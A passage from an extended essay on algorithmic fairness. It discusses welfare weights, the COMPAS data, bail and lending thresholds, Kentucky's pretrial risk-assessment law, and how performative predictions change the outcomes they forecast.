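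*Success versus decisiveness* (2004) states the distinction precisely for voting. The probability that a voter gets the result she votes for is the probability that she gets it because her vote is decisive, plus the probability that she gets it when her vote makes no difference. Suppose a board of three decides by majority and every pattern of votes is equally likely. A member's vote is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens in 50% of cases. In another 25%, all three agree, and she gets her result through luck. She therefore succeeds in 75% of cases. An outsider who always happens to want what she votes for also succeeds in 75% of cases, but entirely through luck.

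The graduates are in the outsider's position. Their high weight shows that the rule serves them, but if they had wanted the places to go to lone parents, the council would have carried on as before. If the agency had started paying for increases in income instead of completed courses, the places would have gone to lone parents. The agency thus has power over the objective but no welfare weight, because only the people the rule assesses have weights. Implied welfare weights help identify whom a rule benefits, but not who chose the objective.

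Lukes and Haglund would dispute that the graduates are merely lucky. The political scientist Keith Dowding developed Barry's idea into a theory of "systematic luck", in which some people regularly get what they want without acting because of how society is structured. Lukes and Haglund object that calling such a pattern luck discourages people from asking what keeps it going. They also deny that power has to be deliberate. In their view, investors exercise power when their decisions put strangers out of work, whether or not they intend to, and politicians who need investment will try to please them without being asked. The council may likewise favour graduates because it expects them to complain effectively if it doesn't, even if no graduate has ever complained.

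Dowding's account suggests a way to tell luck from power, since people who are lucky but not powerful cannot respond when somebody challenges their interests. If the agency proposed to pay for income gains and graduates blocked the change, they would have had power all along. The title of *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, a later reply to critics of Dowding's book, also suggests the possibility that graduates could influence the rule by acting together even if no single graduate could.

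An observed pattern of benefits is not enough to establish who sets an algorithm's objective. *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny, 2023) gives the example of Jones, who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. It nearly always rains when he prays and seldom when he doesn't, but he has no power over the weather, because the rain would have come anyway. To assess someone's power, we have to ask what would happen if that person acted differently while everything up to that moment stayed the same. An auditor who finds that an algorithm consistently favours one group has found a correlation like the one between Jones's prayers and the rain.

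### A simulation with the COMPAS data

Kasy and Abebe also compared fairness and inequality in the data from the COMPAS dispute. They kept ProPublica's threshold, used its measure of reoffending as M and took time in jail as Y. They compared three scenarios. In the "affirmative action" scenario, they lowered every Black defendant's score by one point and raised every white defendant's by one. The status quo scenario kept the original scores. Under perfect prediction, everyone who was later rearrested scored 10 and everyone else scored 1. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method, to estimate how much a flag lengthens jail time for people with given features. They then used these estimates to fill in each person's jail time.

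| | Affirmative action | Status quo | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants flagged | 49% | 59% | 52% |
| White defendants flagged | 47% | 35% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value, Black defendants | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value, white defendants | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Mean days in jail, Black defendants | 49.1 | 53.0 | 65.9 |
| Mean days in jail, white defendants | 36.9 | 29.5 | 42.9 |
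| Black–white gap in mean days | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| Interquartile range in days, all defendants | 23.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |

The gap in positive predictive value shrinks from 12 percentage points under affirmative action to 4 under the status quo and zero under perfect prediction, so each step makes the scores fairer by the standard of predictive parity. Kasy and Abebe report that inequality nevertheless grows at each step, both between and within racial groups. In their figures, moving from affirmative action to the status quo nearly doubles the racial gap in jail time but barely changes the interquartile range, the difference between defendants at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Moving to perfect prediction more than doubles that range but leaves the racial gap almost the same. The extra inequality at the last step is therefore mostly within the groups, between people who were rearrested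 and people who were not.

Unlike the hiring examples, the simulation keeps the share of defendants flagged almost constant, at 48% or 49%. This makes it more convincing that the racial gap doubles because of who is flagged. It also makes it rather puzzling that average jail time rises from 44 to 57 days under perfect prediction. Kasy and Abebe estimate that a flag adds roughly 70 to 90 days for nearly everyone, so giving the same number of flags to different people should not change the average so much. Part of the increase may come from how the simulation fills in jail times.

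The estimates also depend on the strong assumption that scores are as good as random among people with the same recorded features. These features are race, sex, age, juvenile and adult criminal history, and the seriousness of the charge. But COMPAS also uses a defendant's answers to a questionnaire, and a judge may know things that neither COMPAS nor the data include. If defendants with high scores would have spent longer in jail anyway, the simulation exaggerates the effect of a flag. Kasy (2024) calls the assumption "Not credible, but useful for illustration" in the lecture slides *Fairness and machine learning*. The simulation shows that the two standards can diverge in realistic data, but its figures are not reliable estimates of what a change to COMPAS would do.

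### Auditing outcomes

The same ideas lead to a procedure for auditing a change of algorithm. The auditor first chooses an outcome that matters to people, a measure of inequality or welfare, and a population. Suppose the auditor chooses income and its variance across the whole country, where the average income is £30,000 and the variance is 100 with income in thousands of pounds.

The auditor next calculates how much each person's income contributes to the variance. Statisticians call this contribution an influence function. For variance, it is the squared distance from the average minus the current variance. Someone who earns £20,000 contributes 10² − 100, or 0, and someone who earns £30,000 contributes −100. A loan that would raise a person's income from £20,000 to £30,000 would therefore change their contribution by −100. The auditor estimates such effects for people with different features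 and multiplies each by the change in their chance of a loan under the new algorithm. If that chance rises by 10 percentage points for half of the applicants and stays the same for the rest, the average change in contribution is −5. If applicants make up 2% of the population, national variance falls by about 0.1. This approximation works best for small changes.

Each step of such an audit is no harder than much of the work in empirical economics. The main obstacle is that the auditor needs to compare similar people whom the institution treated differently. Kasy's review points out that a rule provides no such comparisons if it always gives people with the same features the same decision. Only the institution can run the experiment that would supply them, as is also the case with missing repayment records.

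### Profit, welfare and the people who choose

In the review, Kasy develops the contrast into two approaches to evaluating decisions. In one example, a company uses an algorithm to predict which employees will contribute most to profit, and promotes them. It passes over two Black employees because the algorithm predicts that Lakisha will have children and Jamal will have to care for older relatives. An economist testifies that the system does not discriminate, since it maximises profit as intended. Kasy attributes this verdict to the "fairness paradigm", in which the test is whether profit or a similar objective justifies unequal treatment. He prefers the "welfare paradigm", which focuses on how decisions affect people's lives and usually gives more weight to those who are worse off.

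Kasy still sees a use for research on bias, because biased predictions may be one cause of unequal welfare. But he suspects they are not a central cause of racial inequality if firms maximise profit and predict well. Algorithms can also increase inequality without bias, for example by offering lower wages to people who cannot easily move to another job.

The argument applies more easily to firms than to courts. A court that tries to prevent violence is pursuing an aim that many defendants share, and the victims are often their own neighbours. The welfare approach also still requires somebody to make contestable choices. Kasy himself lists several, such as whether to count only citizens, and whether to measure people's resources, opportunities or what they achieve. Whoever makes these choices has the same kind of power over design as the employer who decides what counts as merit.

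Kasy argues in *The Means of Prediction* (2025) that the choices should be democratic. The title refers to the data, computing infrastructure, expertise and energy needed to build AI systems. Kasy argues that whoever controls these resources also controls the systems' objectives. In a review, Autor (2026) highlights the book's argument that individual rights over data cannot solve the problem. Algorithms learn patterns from many people, so a person who withholds their own records hardly affects what a firm can predict about them.

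In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality, Kasy proposed two steps. The law would first require anyone who runs an automated decision system to disclose its objective. Later, the people affected would help choose the objective, perhaps through councils of randomly selected citizens whose decisions could be binding. He cited Ireland, where about 100 randomly chosen people debated questions such as marriage equality and abortion, then recommended liberalising the law.

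Reviewers disagree about whether the first step would achieve much. Tao (2026), in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, objects that people who know what a system is supposed to maximise may still not know what it does, because it may rely on hidden proxies. A reviewer in Spring Magazine considers the book's treatment of explainability its greatest contribution to progressive movements. Lakisha's case supports Tao's objection. Her employer could truthfully announce that it promotes people according to their expected contribution to profit, and she would still not know that the algorithm had marked her down because she might have children. Tao also thinks the book pays too little attention to systems that generate text and images, which can influence the public debate that democratic control depends on.

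Autor accepts much of the diagnosis but expects Kasy's faith in democracy to draw some derision, given the current state of Western democracies. He also notes that Kasy does not fully address whether the argument is specific to AI or applies to concentrated corporate power in general. The formal model is not specific to AI, since a hiring committee that ranked applicants by hand would have the same objective and could pass the same tests. For Autor, what sets AI apart is how companies obtained their data. He finds Kasy's comparison with the enclosure of common land persuasive, because AI companies have turned decades of unpaid public contributions to the internet into private profit.

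Democratic control can also leave a minority without power over the outcome. In Ingham and Kolodny's main example, a country has 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters, and the white voters all support white supremacy in every referendum. Every vote has equal weight, but the black minority as a group can never change the result. Defendants could be in a similar position if a randomly selected council chose the objective of a bail algorithm. They are a small minority in any county, so the council would probably include very few of them, and it could give almost no weight to the harm of being in jail. Kasy wants the people affected by an algorithm to control it, which might justify giving defendants extra seats. But victims of crime have a stake too, and somebody would have to decide how many seats each group should have.

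## How a score becomes a decision

A bail algorithm's score can lead to jail or help only after someone sets a threshold and decides what will happen to the people who reach it. In the first worked example, everyone scored 0.8 or 0.2, and the system flagged those who scored 0.8. They included 100 of the 500 negatives in group A and 40 of the 680 in group B.

If a flag means jail, negatives in group A have the stronger complaint, because the county needlessly locks up 20% of them, compared with 5.9% in group B. Suppose the county instead gives each flagged person a caseworker who helps them find work and housing. A mistaken flag then does little harm, and the positives whom the system misses have the complaint. It misses 160 of 320 in group B (50%) and 100 of 500 in group A (20%). The scores, threshold and error rates haven't changed, but group B is now the disadvantaged group. An auditor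 who looked only at false positive rates would report that the caseworker programme was unfair to group A, even though its members get 500 of the 700 caseworkers.

The difference matters a great deal to the person being scored. The Intercept (2020) quotes a man whose risk assessment helped put him in jail: "There's no hands to help, there's just hands pointing at you."

### The cost of an error

Long worked out a threshold for detention from the costs of the two possible errors. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, do this for a bank that gains α if a borrower repays, loses β if the borrower defaults, and could earn γ by investing the money elsewhere. If p is the probability of repayment, the bank does best to lend when

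pα − (1 − p)β > γ, or equivalently p > (β + γ) / (α + β)

With α at £1,000, β at £5,000 and γ at £200, the bank lends to anyone whose probability of repayment exceeds 87%. If it raises its interest rate so that a repaid loan earns £1,500, the threshold falls to 80%, assuming the higher rate does not itself cause defaults. The formula includes only the bank's gains and losses. What a reliable applicant loses when the bank turns her down affects the threshold only if the bank or a regulator adds it.

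The same reasoning gives the county different thresholds for jail and for caseworkers. The table applies three of them to the two groups.

| How the county weighs the costs | Threshold | People flagged | False positive rate, A and B | False negative rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caseworker costs a tenth of what helping a positive saves | 10% | Everyone | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Jailing a negative is as bad as releasing a positive | 50% | Those scoring 0.8 | 20% and 5.9% | 20% and 50% |
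| Jailing a negative is nine times as bad as releasing a positive | 90% | Nobody | 0% and 0% | 100% and 100% |

The scores are the same at all three thresholds, but equalised odds fails at the middle one and holds at the other two. Predictive parity holds at the middle threshold but fails at the lowest, because everyone is flagged there and the groups' base rates differ (50% and 32%). With a wider range of scores, the gaps would not disappear so completely, but they would still depend on where the county set the threshold.

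### A month in jail and an assault

Decisions about pretrial detention weigh one person's liberty against another's safety. American constitutional law allows detention when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the defendant's interest in liberty, but it does not specify how to compare the two. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson used a survey to compare them directly, without putting a price on either. They asked people to imagine being both the detainee and the victim. For example, they asked how much time in jail would be as bad as being burgled, and whether respondents would choose a month in jail or a burglary.

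The median respondent considered a day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and social class, and regardless of whether respondents had been in jail or been victims of crime.

These answers imply extremely high thresholds. Detention prevents more harm than it causes only if the probability of the crime, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the harm of being in jail. If a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, even a 50% chance of an assault that month is not enough. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of COMPAS in which the highest-risk defendants had only a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offence. Rearrest rates leave out the many violent crimes that police miss, but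 even if the true risk were 5%, a court would still have to jail 20 people. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people whose detention would be justified by this standard.

Kasy and Abebe's method of inferring welfare weights from decisions also applies here. If the violent offence is about as bad as an aggravated assault, a court that jails these defendants for a month to prevent violence acts as if a victim's suffering counted 40 times as much as a detainee's. Stevenson and Mayson suspect courts do discount detainees' welfare, perhaps because people assume defendants are guilty, or because defendants are disproportionately Black, brown and poor. They argue that this discount is very hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence.

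The survey leaves out the public cost of jails and the fear that crime causes in a neighbourhood, although Stevenson and Mayson expect both detention and crime to cause indirect harms. They also don't consider detention to stop people from fleeing. Respondents disagreed, so a legislature could side with those who minded jail less than the median respondent did. But to justify current practice, it would have to treat jail as far less bad relative to crime. Even if a month in jail were only a quarter as bad as an assault, the threshold would be 25%, ten times the risk in the COMPAS study.

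### Equal rates through unequal thresholds

Equalising flagging rates or error rates across groups that differ in risk usually means treating some equally risky people differently. Scantamburlo and colleagues report that the best rule for statistical parity, or for equality in only one error rate, is a separate threshold for each group. Equalised odds also needs some randomisation, as in the first worked example.

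Predictive parity can even require a bank to reject some of its most reliable applicants while accepting less reliable ones. Suppose 300 loan applicants each have a 90% chance of repaying and another 300 each have a 70% chance, and the bank has to match the 75% repayment rate of accepted applicants from another group. If it accepts all 600, 80% will repay, which is too many. It can lower the rate to 75% by accepting everyone with a 70% chance but only 100 of those with a 90% chance, and rejecting the other 200.

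Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, who draw on technical work by Corbett-Davies and others, argue that enforcing parity often harms the people it is supposed to protect. Their main example is diabetes screening with a risk threshold of 1.5%. They estimate that 93% of Asian patients, 90% of Hispanic patients, 88% of Black patients and 76% of white patients were above this threshold. To screen 85% of every group, a clinic would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. White patients with a risk between 1% and 1.5% would then take a test whose drawbacks outweigh its expected benefit to them, while Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would miss a test that they could expect to benefit from overall.

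Equalising false negative rates causes similar harm. With a single threshold of 1.5%, the clinic fails to screen 1.7% of white patients who have diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients who have it. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both rates 0.7%. Some white patients would learn that they were ill, but on average both groups would be worse off.

Parity has a different effect when resources are scarce. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues imagine a city where 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents have court dates, and where people who miss court may go to jail. The city has $10,000 to spend on rides to the courthouse. Black residents live farther away on average, so their rides cost more. The table shows how many people avoid jail under five ways of allocating the rides.

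| Share of rides for Black residents | Black people who avoid jail | White people who avoid jail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 610 | 680 |
| 30% | 220 | 510 | 730 |
| 50% | 355 | 355 | 710 |
| 70% | 430 | 190 | 620 |
| 90% | 470 | 50 | 520 |

Moving from the most efficient option, 30%, to equal shares means 20 more people go to jail overall, but 135 more Black people stay out of it. Here parity does help the group it is meant to help, but it harms others. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues do not think there is a correct answer. When they asked 144 Americans to choose, only 19% chose the most efficient option, and the average respondent wanted 55% of the rides to go to Black residents.

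### What the calculations hold fixed

Critics can reply that this argument takes the budget, the treatment and the alternatives as given. The conflict over rides exists because they are expensive and the city has only $10,000. If the court held some hearings by video, or opened a branch in a more distant neighbourhood, much of the conflict would go away. Likewise, part of the cost of a diabetes test is the income a patient loses by taking time off work. Paid leave would lower the threshold at which screening is worthwhile, and if it fell far enough for the clinic to screen everybody, the rates would be equal and nobody would be worse off.

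The county's caseworker programme has 700 places, enough for the people who score 0.8. With a budget for 1,350, it could also help half of the 1,300 people who score 0.2, chosen by lottery. On average, the share of positives it misses would fall from 50% to 25% in group B and from 20% to 10% in group A. The gap between the groups would halve without anyone losing a place.

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyse public services that rank people and help them in order until the money runs out. Using shelter data from a large North American city, they model a rule that houses families before single adults. The rule does not mention refugees, but refugee claimants in the city are more likely than other people in shelters to be there with their families. If there is housing for only 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of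 everyone else get it, so a refugee's chance is about a quarter higher. Reserving 70% of the housing for families and 30% for single adults would roughly halve this advantage. With enough housing for everyone, a ranking would create no gap. An official may think a difference of about one percentage point is unimportant, but Moon and Guha suggest that people waiting for housing are more likely to notice the ratio.

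The alternatives to jail also matter. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. The programme reduced the total time they spent in jail by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. The programme freed many people without needing better predictions of what they would do.

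This reply is stronger against a legislature than against a doctor, who cannot increase her own budget and has to decide whom to test this week. It also doesn't justify parity as a rule, because using different thresholds for patients with the same risk directs tests to the wrong people, however cheap screening becomes. But a calculation that takes this year's budget as given will make a conflict between groups look like a fact about their risks, even where someone with more authority could make the conflict much smaller.

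### Kentucky's judges

A threshold's effect also depends on the officials who apply it. Most American judges see a risk assessment and then decide for themselves, and Kentucky provides unusually clear evidence of how they use it. In 2011, court staff there scored each arrested person from 0 to 24 points using 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. They then telephoned a judge and reported whether the person's risk was low (up to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), and the judge set bail within a few minutes. Requiring money for release can amount to detention. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky defendant who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

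In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The scoring did not change, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". About 90% of cases qualified for the recommendation, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants on these terms. The legislature used the cut-off to make judges more lenient, setting it at 14 points when 4 would have matched what they were already doing.

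Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed more than 130,000 bail decisions from just before and after the change. High-risk defendants received no recommendation, so they served as a comparison group. Relative to them, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose 15 percentage points, from a starting point of 31%. Before the law, defendants just below the 14-point cut-off were 6.1 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Afterwards the difference was 13.7 percentage points, which suggests the recommendation itself added 7.6.

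Some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the law required otherwise, so part of the increase may have come from new information. In a revised version of the paper, Albright (2025) allows for this and estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

Albright's explanation is that the law changed how much blame a judge would face for a mistake. Kentucky elects its judges, so voters can blame them if someone they release commits a crime. But as McKay points out, nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have behaved well. In Albright's model, a judge requires money when the probability of misconduct times the blame for it exceeds the probability that the defendant will end up in jail times the burden of jailing them. Suppose half of the defendants who have to pay cannot, and the judge minds the blame ten times as much as the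 burden of jailing someone. The judge will then require money from anyone whose risk exceeds 5%. If the recommendation lets the judge pass half of the blame to the legislature, the threshold rises to 10%, even though the judge has learned nothing new about any defendant.

The law raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had fared about equally well. If every judge had followed the recommendation, differences in risk levels would have produced an overall gap of 3.3 points, but the actual gap was 9.3.

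Most of this disparity arose because judges in different places responded differently, not because individual judges treated their Black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed for each judge's response to the law, the racial difference in its effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. A judge's response was about 4 points weaker for every 10-point increase in the Black share of the judge's defendants. Judges in more racially mixed counties may have expected the recommendation to give them less political protection. But the link with the Black share of defendants is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural, so the explanation could be something else about Kentucky's cities.

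An auditor who checked one judge at a time might therefore find little wrong, even as the statewide gap grew. Auditing the scores would not have revealed the problem either, because the law did not change the scoring.

Removing judges' discretion would have narrowed the gap in Kentucky, but it does not always do so. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had fully complied with an algorithm's sentencing recommendations. Racial disparities might have increased slightly, and the relative incarceration rate of defendants under 23 would have risen most. Changing a tool's recommendations can also make officials harsher. Albright cites research by Hausman on the American immigration authorities, whose release rate fell by 50% after they removed release recommendations from their tool, although the tool's predictions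 changed at the same time.

### Prediction and allocation

Someone who wants to separate fairness criteria from power can accept all of this and say that whoever builds the model is responsible for the prediction, while the legislature, county or judge is responsible for what people do with it. Scantamburlo and colleagues discuss a version of this view in which fairness concerns a model's statistical properties and justice concerns the allocation of goods. They hold instead that only a whole decision system can be fair or unfair, because a prediction affects no one until somebody uses it. Hedden would disagree, since he thinks a belief can be unfair before anyone acts on it. Narayanan would widen the inquiry further to include matters such as whether people can appeal.

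Assigning responsibility in this way works fairly well for calibration. Calibration does not depend on a threshold, so a company can promise it for the groups and records it has tested without knowing whether its customer will use the scores to jail people or help them.

Error rates are different, because they are defined relative to a threshold. In the example above, the county could make equalised odds hold or fail just by changing how it weighed the two kinds of mistake. To guarantee equal error rates at every threshold the county could choose, the company would need scores that were distributed identically among the negatives of both groups, and identically among the positives. The two groups would then have the same average score among negatives and the same average score among positives. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this is impossible for calibrated but imperfect scores when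 base rates differ. So the company cannot guarantee equalised odds while the county is free to choose the threshold.

The county can give up that freedom by committing to a decision rule in advance. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that a modeller can then build a fairness constraint into the model. A decision-maker who would rather keep control needs more information from the modeller, including how risk is distributed within each group and whether the scores are calibrated for each group. The modeller needs to know which groups the decision-maker cares about. A county that buys only a score from 1 to 10 may be unable to equalise error rates even if it wants to.

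It is also hard to separate the prediction from the decision. Kentucky's judges heard "low" or "moderate" instead of a number, and the law recommended the same treatment for both. Yet Albright found that after the law took effect, defendants just on the "low" side of the cutoff were 8.3 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just on the "moderate" side. The people who set the cutoff therefore influenced bail decisions, though they seemed only to be describing risk.

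Dividing responsibility can leave nobody answerable for the threshold. Albright quotes a report that judges in New York City "routinely stated" that they had released people only because the law forced them to. Kentucky's legislature could say that its judges were free to override the recommendation, and a company could say that it had only supplied a score. These statements might all be true, and a defendant would still not know whom to hold responsible. A law could name the body that sets the threshold and make it publish how heavily it weighs each kind of error. Even then, that body could promise equal error rates only for its own rule, because judges who can override the rule will produce their own error rates.

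## When predictions change the outcomes they predict

Even if a county's judges always follow its decision rule, their decisions affect what people do next. A defendant who loses a job while in jail may become more likely to commit an offence, while one who gets a caseworker may become less likely to. The county then checks its predictions against outcomes it has partly caused.

A prediction is performative if using it changes the data or outcomes it is about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that an authoritative, widely circulated forecast would change the economic activity it described, so accurate economic forecasting was impossible. Some predictions help bring about what they predict. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which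 makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Others defeat themselves, as when a traffic service reports that a road is clear and so many drivers switch to it that it becomes congested.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. Let R(p) be the outcome when someone publishes the forecast p. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. Suppose 70% of drivers use a bridge if the forecast is 20%, and 30% use it if the forecast is 80%. The first forecast is too low and the second is too high, so if drivers' response changes gradually with the forecast, some forecast in between must be right. If the response is linear, that forecast is 50%.

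Machine learning normally assumes that the data come from a fixed source, unaffected by the choice of model. The theory of performative prediction replaces this source with a "distribution map", D(θ), which gives the data that would result from using a model with settings θ. A model is stable if it predicts the data resulting from its own use at least as well as any other model would. It is optimal if no other model would make smaller errors when used in its place. A stable model can be far from optimal, because its own data do not show what would have happened under the alternatives. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers.

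### A score that causes defaults

As discussed earlier, higher interest makes default more likely, and Fybish and Susnjak note in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2025) that this also applies when a model's score sets the rate. Suppose that 500 of a bank's 1,000 borrowers would default on its ordinary terms, but its model gives every borrower a default risk score of 0.8. The bank therefore charges them much more interest, and 800 default. An auditor who compares the scores with the records will find perfect calibration, although the bank's higher rate caused 300 of the defaults.

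A second group of 1,000 borrowers would also default at a rate of 50% on ordinary terms. The bank gives them a score of 0.5 and charges them the ordinary rate, and 500 default. Calibration within groups holds, yet the bank has treated two equally reliable groups very differently. The groups' base rates are now 80% and 50%, and the bank could cite the impossibility theorem to explain its unequal error rates, even though its own scores created the difference in base rates.

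For the first group, scores of 0.5 and 0.8 would both come true, so calibration gives the bank no reason to prefer either. The score of 0.8 would be more accurate, even though it would lead more borrowers to default. The average squared error of a calibrated score p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 and 0.16 for 0.8. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or finding patterns in existing data, from steering, or pushing people towards behaviour that suits the predictor. A bank that cared only about accurate predictions would steer these borrowers towards default.

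Retraining the model on new data would not correct the score, because the default rate in the new data is 80%. Retraining would help if the higher interest rate did less damage. Suppose that borrowers with a score of p defaulted at a rate of 0.2 + 0.6p. Those with a score of 0.8 would default 68% of the time, so the bank would lower their score to 0.68. Their default rate would then fall to about 61%, and further rounds would bring the score down towards 0.5. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a general theorem that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if the measure of error is suitably well-behaved and changes in the model affect the data weakly enough. A legal cap on interest rates might therefore do more to correct the bank's score than better data would.

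An auditor could also compare borrowers just above and just below a score at which the bank raises its rate, as Albright compared defendants on either side of Kentucky's cut-offs. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, researchers can recover the effect of predictions if the institution recorded them and either randomised them or used only a few distinct values. This is not guaranteed if the score is a smooth, fixed function of a person's data.

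### Calibrated before and after

The bank's score was wrong for these borrowers until the bank acted on it. Medical researchers usually start with a model that is accurate for past patients, and a hospital then uses it to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that using an accurate model this way can also do harm.

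In the paper's main example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. To reduce overtreatment, it starts treating only those a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who benefit.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without treatment. Of 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without it. The model's scores for the two groups, 0.6 and 0.4, are calibrated to the centre's past records. After the change in policy, 20 more patients die, yet a monitor would see the model become better at telling survivors from non-survivors. One standard measure of this ability rises from 0.60 to 0.71. It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor has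 a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

Calibration does register the change, because only 20% of the patients who score 0.4 now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a theorem about this. Let π₀(x) be 1 if the hospital used to treat patients of type x and 0 if it did not, and let π₁(x) be the same for the new policy. Let s₁(x) be the share of these patients who have the outcome if treated, and s₀(x) the share who have it if untreated. The new policy changes the rate of the outcome among them by

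(π₁(x) − π₀(x)) × (s₁(x) − s₀(x))

For fast-growing tumours this is (0 − 1) × (0.4 − 0.2), a fall of 20 percentage points. If the model is calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it, the outcome rate for each type cannot have changed, so one of the two factors must be zero. Either the hospital treats these patients as it did before, or it has changed their treatment without affecting the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions.

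The proof assumes a single yes-or-no feature, a past policy that treated everyone or nobody, and an unchanged mix of patients. A weaker result requires only the unchanged mix. If the same kinds of patients keep getting the same scores and calibration still holds, the overall rate of the outcome stays the same, because calibrated scores average out to the base rate.

The conclusion is a little too strong, because the theorem rules out an improvement only in the outcome that the model predicts, and a treatment can matter for other reasons. If the centre had stopped treating slow-growing tumours instead, survival would have been unchanged and the model would still be calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects.

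The table compares these cases with the bank and with a hospital that sends nurses to the homes of patients likely to be readmitted.

| Action | Score | Rate before | Rate after | Calibrated before? | Calibrated after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank charges borrowers more | 0.8 (default) | 50% | 80% | No | Yes |
| Centre stops treating fast-growing tumours | 0.4 (survival) | 40% | 20% | Yes | No |
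| Centre stops treating slow-growing tumours | 0.6 (survival) | 60% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital sends nurses to patients' homes | 0.6 (return) | 60% | 36% | Yes | No |

The hospital's scores stop being calibrated because the visits work. A regulator that insisted on calibration after deployment would penalise the hospital while approving of the bank. If the visits helped women more than men, the scores would also be off by different amounts for men and women, and an auditor might report this effect of the visits as unfairness. Retraining creates the opposite problem at the cancer centre. A model trained on the new records would give fast-growing tumours a score of 0.2, which would be calibrated as long as the centre kept refusing to treat them.

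Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations of treatment effects and patient types. At ordinary effect sizes, some policies harmed patients while improving the model's apparent performance, sometimes by more than 0.1 on the measure above. The simulations do not show how often hospitals adopt such policies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to randomly selected doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. They note that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus mostly on predictive performance.

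### Whether social events are predictable

The 1954 result showed that a self-consistent forecast exists if people respond smoothly, but not how to find it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even when outcomes respond abruptly to them. This matters because many institutions act on thresholds. If a school gives extra attention to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below 60%, a tiny change in the score can have a large effect.

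The method works by trial and error, one person at a time. The forecaster makes a prediction, observes the outcome and adjusts the rule. Afterwards, the forecaster picks one of the rules used at random for each new person. As with ordinary calibration, halving the error takes about four times as many people. The predictions can also be multicalibrated, which takes nearly the same amount of data and computation as when predictions do not affect outcomes. The theorem covers cases where predictions change people's outcomes but do not change the features used to make the predictions. The method also requires someone with the authority to test imperfect rules on real people.

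Perdomo then shows that such predictions may be the worst available. In the example, people have no distinguishing features. If the forecast p is 0.5 or lower, the outcome occurs with probability p + 0.01, and if it is higher, with probability p − 0.01. No single forecast therefore matches the probability it produces. But a forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will be right on average, and no test that varies smoothly with the forecast will detect a noticeable error. These forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their average squared error is about 0.25, nearly the highest possible here. Forecasting 0 for everyone would reduce the error to 0.01, because only 1% of people would then have the outcome.

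Forecasting 1 for everyone would be just as accurate, since 99% of people would have the outcome. If the outcome is dropping out of school, 99% of students would drop out under this forecast, compared with 1% under the other. A forecaster can't use calibration or accuracy to choose between them. Perdomo points out that a forecaster can instead use a measure of success that rewards particular outcomes, but then somebody has to choose which outcomes to reward.

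### Who can make a forecast come true

If an unknown blogger predicted that the 1,000 borrowers would default at a rate of 80%, they would go on defaulting at 50%. The bank can make the same prediction come true because it sets their interest rate. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure this ability. They define a firm's performative power over a population U as

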